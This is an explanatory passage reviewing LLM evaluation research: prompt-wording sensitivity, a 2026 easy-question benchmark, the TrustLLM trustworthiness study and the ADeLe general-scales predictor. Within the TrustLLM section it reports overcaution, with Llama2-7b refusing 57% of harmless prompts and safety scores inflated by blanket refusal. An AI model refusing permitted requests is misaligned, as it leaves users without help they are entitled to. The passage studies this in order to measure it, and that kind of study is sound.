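The high correlations overstate how closely the abilities are related, because all three tests use the same original questions. A model that doesn't know a fact will usually miss the question in every version. Subtracting each score from the model's original score removes much of this overlap. Across the 12 published results (six models on two benchmarks), the resulting drops for language understanding and domain knowledge are almost uncorrelated. Twelve noisy results can't show that the abilities are separate,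 but the high correlations don't show that they are a single ability either.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, lists dynamic tests as one response to a crisis in LLM evaluation. It also warns that LLMs' sensitivity to prompts challenges a core assumption of psychometrics, that the traits it measures are stable. If a synonym can change the score, evaluators need results from many wordings before they can draw conclusions about a model's ability.

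### Do the findings hold for current models?

DyVal's arithmetic problems are probably easy for the best models of 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity’s First Exam* that AI has helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But models may still be inconsistent. For their benchmark, the Google team tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. The prompts are grouped into families, and Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one seed question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

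The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a correct answer on every repeated try and for every variant in a family, the models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

Part of that gap arises because all four answers must be right. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all four right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The 86% therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to wording the way PDR does, but it is still the more useful number for anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised.

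The exam also provides little evidence about how models handle typos or synonyms. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The questions aren't a fair sample of easy tasks either, because the team kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The results show that such failures persist, but they don't measure how common the failures are in everyday use.

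Kelly and colleagues add that few benchmarks for leading models check repeated runs or close variants, and they know of none that checks both across basic text and image tasks. More than three years after PromptBench, evaluators still commonly judge a model by a single score on one wording of each prompt.

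## Large joint studies of trustworthiness and general abilities

Wang's group mostly tested one kind of weakness at a time, but two larger studies he co-authored describe models more broadly. TrustLLM tested 16 models for truthfulness, safety and other properties, and the general scales study rated 15 models on 18 scales, most of them for abilities or knowledge. Other people led both studies, so they are weaker evidence of Wang's own views than the papers he supervised.

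### TrustLLM

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) released *TrustLLM* in January 2024 with 70 authors, and presented a version titled *Position* later that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference. *Position* marks 16 people as having made a "major contribution", and Wang is not one of them. The remaining names are listed almost alphabetically by first name, so his place in the list doesn't indicate his role. His authorship shows that he was willing to back the study, but not that he chose its methods.

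The team reviewed 500 papers and settled on eight properties that a trustworthy LLM should have. They tested six of them with more than 30 datasets.

| Property | Meaning | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Representing facts accurately | Most models made things up less in multiple-choice questions than in open-ended tasks |
| Safety | Keeping conversations safe and healthy | Llama2-7b, a small open model, refused 57% of harmless prompts |
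| Fairness | Treating people impartially | GPT-4 was best at identifying stereotypes, with 65% accuracy |
| Robustness | Performing steadily in varied conditions | After small changes to open-ended prompts, answers stayed 88% to 98% similar in meaning, depending on the model |
| Privacy | Protecting people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Nearly all models leaked some information in a test using emails from the company Enron |
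| Machine ethics | Behaving morally | Most models scored below 70% on moral choices with fairly clear answers |
| Transparency | Giving users information about the system and its outputs | Not measured |
| Accountability | Having to justify one's conduct to an authority | Not measured |

Huang and colleagues left out transparency and accountability because both are difficult to benchmark. A benchmark collects a model's answers, which don't show what the developer has disclosed or who will take responsibility for harm.

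More capable models were generally more trustworthy, and the rankings often resembled those on general leaderboards. Some of this overlap arises because the tests partly measure comprehension, since a model needs to understand language well to recognise a stereotype or judge an action. The correlation doesn't show that making a model more capable will make it behave better. Larger Llama 2 models were not consistently more robust on out-of-distribution data, which fits what Wang had reported in his 2023 slides.

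Proprietary models mostly did better on trustworthiness than open ones, which anyone can download. Huang and colleagues call this a serious concern, because people may build untrustworthy open models into their products. But Meta's open Llama 2 models did better than the proprietary ones on many tasks. The Llama 2 models also tended to be overcautious, as the 57% refusal rate shows. A model can score well on safety by refusing anything that looks dangerous, so testers need harmless prompts to detect overcaution.

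Wang's 2023 slides include DecodingTrust, a study of GPT models by other researchers. Its eight headings, which also appear in *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024), are toxicity, stereotypes and bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to adversarial demonstrations (misleading examples in the prompt), privacy, machine ethics and fairness. Three headings concern robustness, and none is truthfulness. TrustLLM has a single heading for robustness and also covers truthfulness and over-refusal.

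TrustLLM has weaknesses that Wang's own group was trying to fix. Many of its datasets are static and public, so later models may have trained on them. Huang and colleagues agree that a small change in wording shouldn't make a good model fail, but they handled this by writing clear, consistent prompts. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it hides the sensitivity to wording that Wang's group built PromptBench to find. The tests are only in English, which may have put Chinese models such as ERNIE at a disadvantage.

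The team scored responses automatically, using keyword matching, a trained classifier, or ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges, depending on the task. Keyword matching can miss an unusually worded refusal. LLM judges can handle more varied answers, which mattered because many models ignored the requested format. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also among the models tested.

Researchers also have no agreed way to combine the six properties. Huang and colleagues published 31 separate rankings and acknowledged the need for a measure of overall trustworthiness. Any such measure would depend on value judgements. Suppose model A refuses every harmful request but answers only 43% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. If both scores count equally, B scores 85 and A scores 71.5. If refusing harmful requests counts for 80% of the total, A scores 88.6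 and B scores 82. The developer of a children's app and the manager of a medical library could reasonably choose different models.

### How the general scales work

An average score is also little help in predicting how a model will do on the next question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but a user can't tell from that whether it will solve a particular one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this with a method known as ADeLe, which compares the abilities a question requires with those a model has.

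*Nature* published the study in 2026. Its supplement lists 26 authors, with Wang 20th (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The corresponding authors are Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia, where Wang used to work. Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits the method to Microsoft researchers working with two universities, while Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says that the University of Cambridge led the study.

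Wang's place in the author list suggests a supporting role, but the study is closer to his known interests than TrustLLM is. He has praised his long collaboration with "Jose", and his group's MPA method also borrowed abilities from psychometrics. The 2023 paper "Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics" does not belong in this record because it is by Xiting Wang and others, not Jindong Wang.

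The method has five steps, which the 2025 preprint describes along with the results below:

1. **Write the scales.** The team wrote 18 rubrics, which describe demand levels from 0 (none) to 5+ and give three example questions for each level. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need.
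2. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 ratings. Each question also got a 19th number, for how hard it is to guess. With four answer options, this is 75%.
3. **Test the model.** For each scale, the team calculated the model's success rate at each level. They used only questions on which no other demand was higher. For example, they would leave a level-3 logic question out of the logic results if it also needed level-5 chemistry.
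4. **Read off its abilities.** They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. The 18 results make up its ability profile.
5. **Predict new results.** For each model, they trained a small program on the questions' 19 numbers and the model's record of right and wrong answers. The program can then estimate the model's chance of success on a new question.

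The curve in step 4 has this general form, where d is the demand level, a is the model's ability and k is the steepness of the curve:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

In the Sally–Anne test, a famous psychology question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues say that this may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. If k is 1 and the question's other demands are well within a model's abilities, a model with an ability of 3 in understanding other minds would have a 1 ÷ (1 + e) = 27% chance of success. With an ability of 5, its chance would be 73%, and being better at quantitative reasoning would not change either figure.

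This calculation predicts the result and gives a possible reason for it, but the real predictor uses all 19 numbers. One of them, the atypicality rating, is especially relevant here. The Sally–Anne test is in many textbooks, so a model may have memorised the answer, and evaluators could see that risk from a low atypicality rating.

An ability score also depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that the team used to test knowledge of natural sciences, and its ability score was 4.3. If the team included every level-5 question 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change.

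The ratings also show what benchmarks test. A set of Chinese civil service questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't separate stronger models from weaker ones very well.

The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

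### Predicting success on new questions

The 15 models ranged from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to its o1, which got 84%. Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words in a question. The other was a Llama model they fine-tuned on the questions' full text.

The table gives two measures of prediction quality. The first is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The second, in brackets, is the expected calibration error in percentage points.

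| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models. "New" means new to the predictor, though the LLMs may have seen the questions in training.

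On familiar tasks, predictors using the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their probabilities were more accurate. On new benchmarks, they were clearly better on both measures. Once the ratings existed, training a predictor for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the fine-tuned Llama.

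An AUROC of 0.747 means the predictor still puts a random success and a random failure in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That may be good enough for choosing which model to send a question to, but not for deciding whether to trust a single medical answer.

Predictions also got worse for reasoning models. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and of varied combinations of demands. They expect a broader set of questions to close the gap but have not yet shown this.

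### The debate over psychometrics

Psychometricians usually estimate a question's difficulty from many test-takers' results. This works for people because human populations change slowly, but developers replace LLMs within months. The *Nature* supplement by Zhou and colleagues describes two studies that used factor analysis, a way of finding a few underlying abilities that explain many scores. Burnell and colleagues found three such abilities in LLMs, while Ilić and Gignac found one.

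The general scales avoid this instability because GPT-4o rates each question from its text and the team calculates each model's abilities from that model's results alone. As in item response theory, which Hernández-Orallo had recommended in 2023, a model's ability is the difficulty level at which it has a 50% chance of success, but the method doesn't need a population of test-takers.

The supplement also gives a reason to think MPA's rewritten questions are harder than the originals. Zhou and colleagues compare such changes to raising the demands on verbal comprehension and attention.

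One objection is that categories of human ability may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues partly agree. They left out working memory and processing speed, which reveal little about AI systems, and drew on research into animals and AI as well as people. They also acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects a culture. Their main defence is that the scales predict results, which makes the scales useful but doesn't show that LLMs have 18 separate abilities. In their preprint, six scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Ratings on some scales also rose and fell together, which the team attributes partly to the choice of benchmarks.

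The levels are also hard to interpret in human terms. Most children can pass the Sally–Anne test by about age five, yet it may rate 4 on a scale that goes up to 5+. The levels don't capture a model's sensitivity to wording either, because a typo hardly changes a question's demands.

Another objection is that an LLM, GPT-4o, rated the questions. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a rating for each through the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds of feedback. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The team adds that human ratings aren't a gold standard either, because nobody knows a question's true level. For the *Nature* version, they also tried DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model as raters.

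GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its own ratings probably don't explain this, because the embeddings and the fine-tuned Llama didn't use them and still predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's on familiar tasks.

The hardest problem is keeping up with newer models. Each profile describes only one model, so evaluators have to test every new one, although a smaller set of questions gives nearly the same profile. The scales may also fail to distinguish the strongest models, because the collection has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models of early 2025 already answered many of those correctly.

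For such models, the 50% point lies beyond most of the data. To fit the curves, the team added an artificial point with no success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that would divide 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Older models would fail most of the new questions, so their scores should barely change.

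Other researchers have reused the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of benchmark questions. It relies on GPT-4o's ratings too, so it doesn't test whether another rater would do as well.

Even an accurate ability profile would leave out much of what TrustLLM tried to measure. A model good at understanding other minds could use that ability to comfort people or to manipulate them. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the general scales study's secondary authors hopes to extend the method to propensities (what a model tends to do). He thinks this could help researchers test whether models are aligned and whether people can control them, though he warns that he is probably biased in the method's favour.
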